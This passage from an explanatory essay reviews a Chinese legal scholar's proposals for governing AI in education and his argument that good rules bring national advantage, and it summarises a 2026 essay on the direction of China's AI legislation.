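He also thinks that courses are losing touch with how students now learn, and that education law should change its priorities accordingly. Finally, he worries, as in his article on governance, that the centre of power in education may move to technology capital. He calls for close attention to the struggle over "cognitive power", which presumably means the power to shape what people know and how they think. If millions of students used the same AI tutor, the company behind it would have some influence over how a generation understood its history, even though no school board had approved the lessons.

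His proposals are to:

- write a "people-oriented" idea of education into the rules
- strengthen people's basic abilities
- extend supervision of AI in education
- set standards for AI applications, with a system of governance to match, and adjust them over time
- borrow good ideas from the governance of technology elsewhere

Most people could agree to this list, which is partly a weakness. The hard choices come later, such as whether a school may require students to use a particular company's tutor, or whether a ministry should be able to inspect how it answers. People who worry about companies also tend to overlook a risk of supervision, which is that taking cognitive power away from a company may simply give it to the government department that supervises the company.

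### Rules and national advantage

Both 2024 articles end with nearly the same phrase. In Yuan's article on governance, an advantage in rules should lead to advantages in industry and institutions, while in the one on education it should lead to an advantage in development. The 2022 phrase "commanding heights" reflects the same idea that good law helps a country get ahead.

This argument has some merit, because companies may invest more readily when they know what they will be liable for, and other countries sometimes copy the first workable set of rules. But the lead would have to come from the same companies Yuan wants to restrain, and duties cost them money. He needs to explain which restraints help the industry and which only slow it down. Yang Xianbin's exemptions for providers are one attempt to make that distinction.

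*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("AI legislation in China: from guarding against risk to seeking fit"), an essay published in June 2026 in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises calls to regulate AI early, strictly and across the board, arguing that they treat risks from different stages and uses of the technology as if they would all arise at once. It attributes many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and how intelligent it is, and recommends that legislators match both to the task.

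Yuan wants research to stay a step ahead, but he does not necessarily want strict rules early on, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. It will matter more as legislators work out the details, because China, according to the essay, has stepped up its research on AI legislation and will move on to drafting. Yuan called for an "AI Development Law" in 2017. His latest work with a confirmed date is the 2024 education article, so his current views on what that law should contain, and on AI agents and robots, are unconfirmed.
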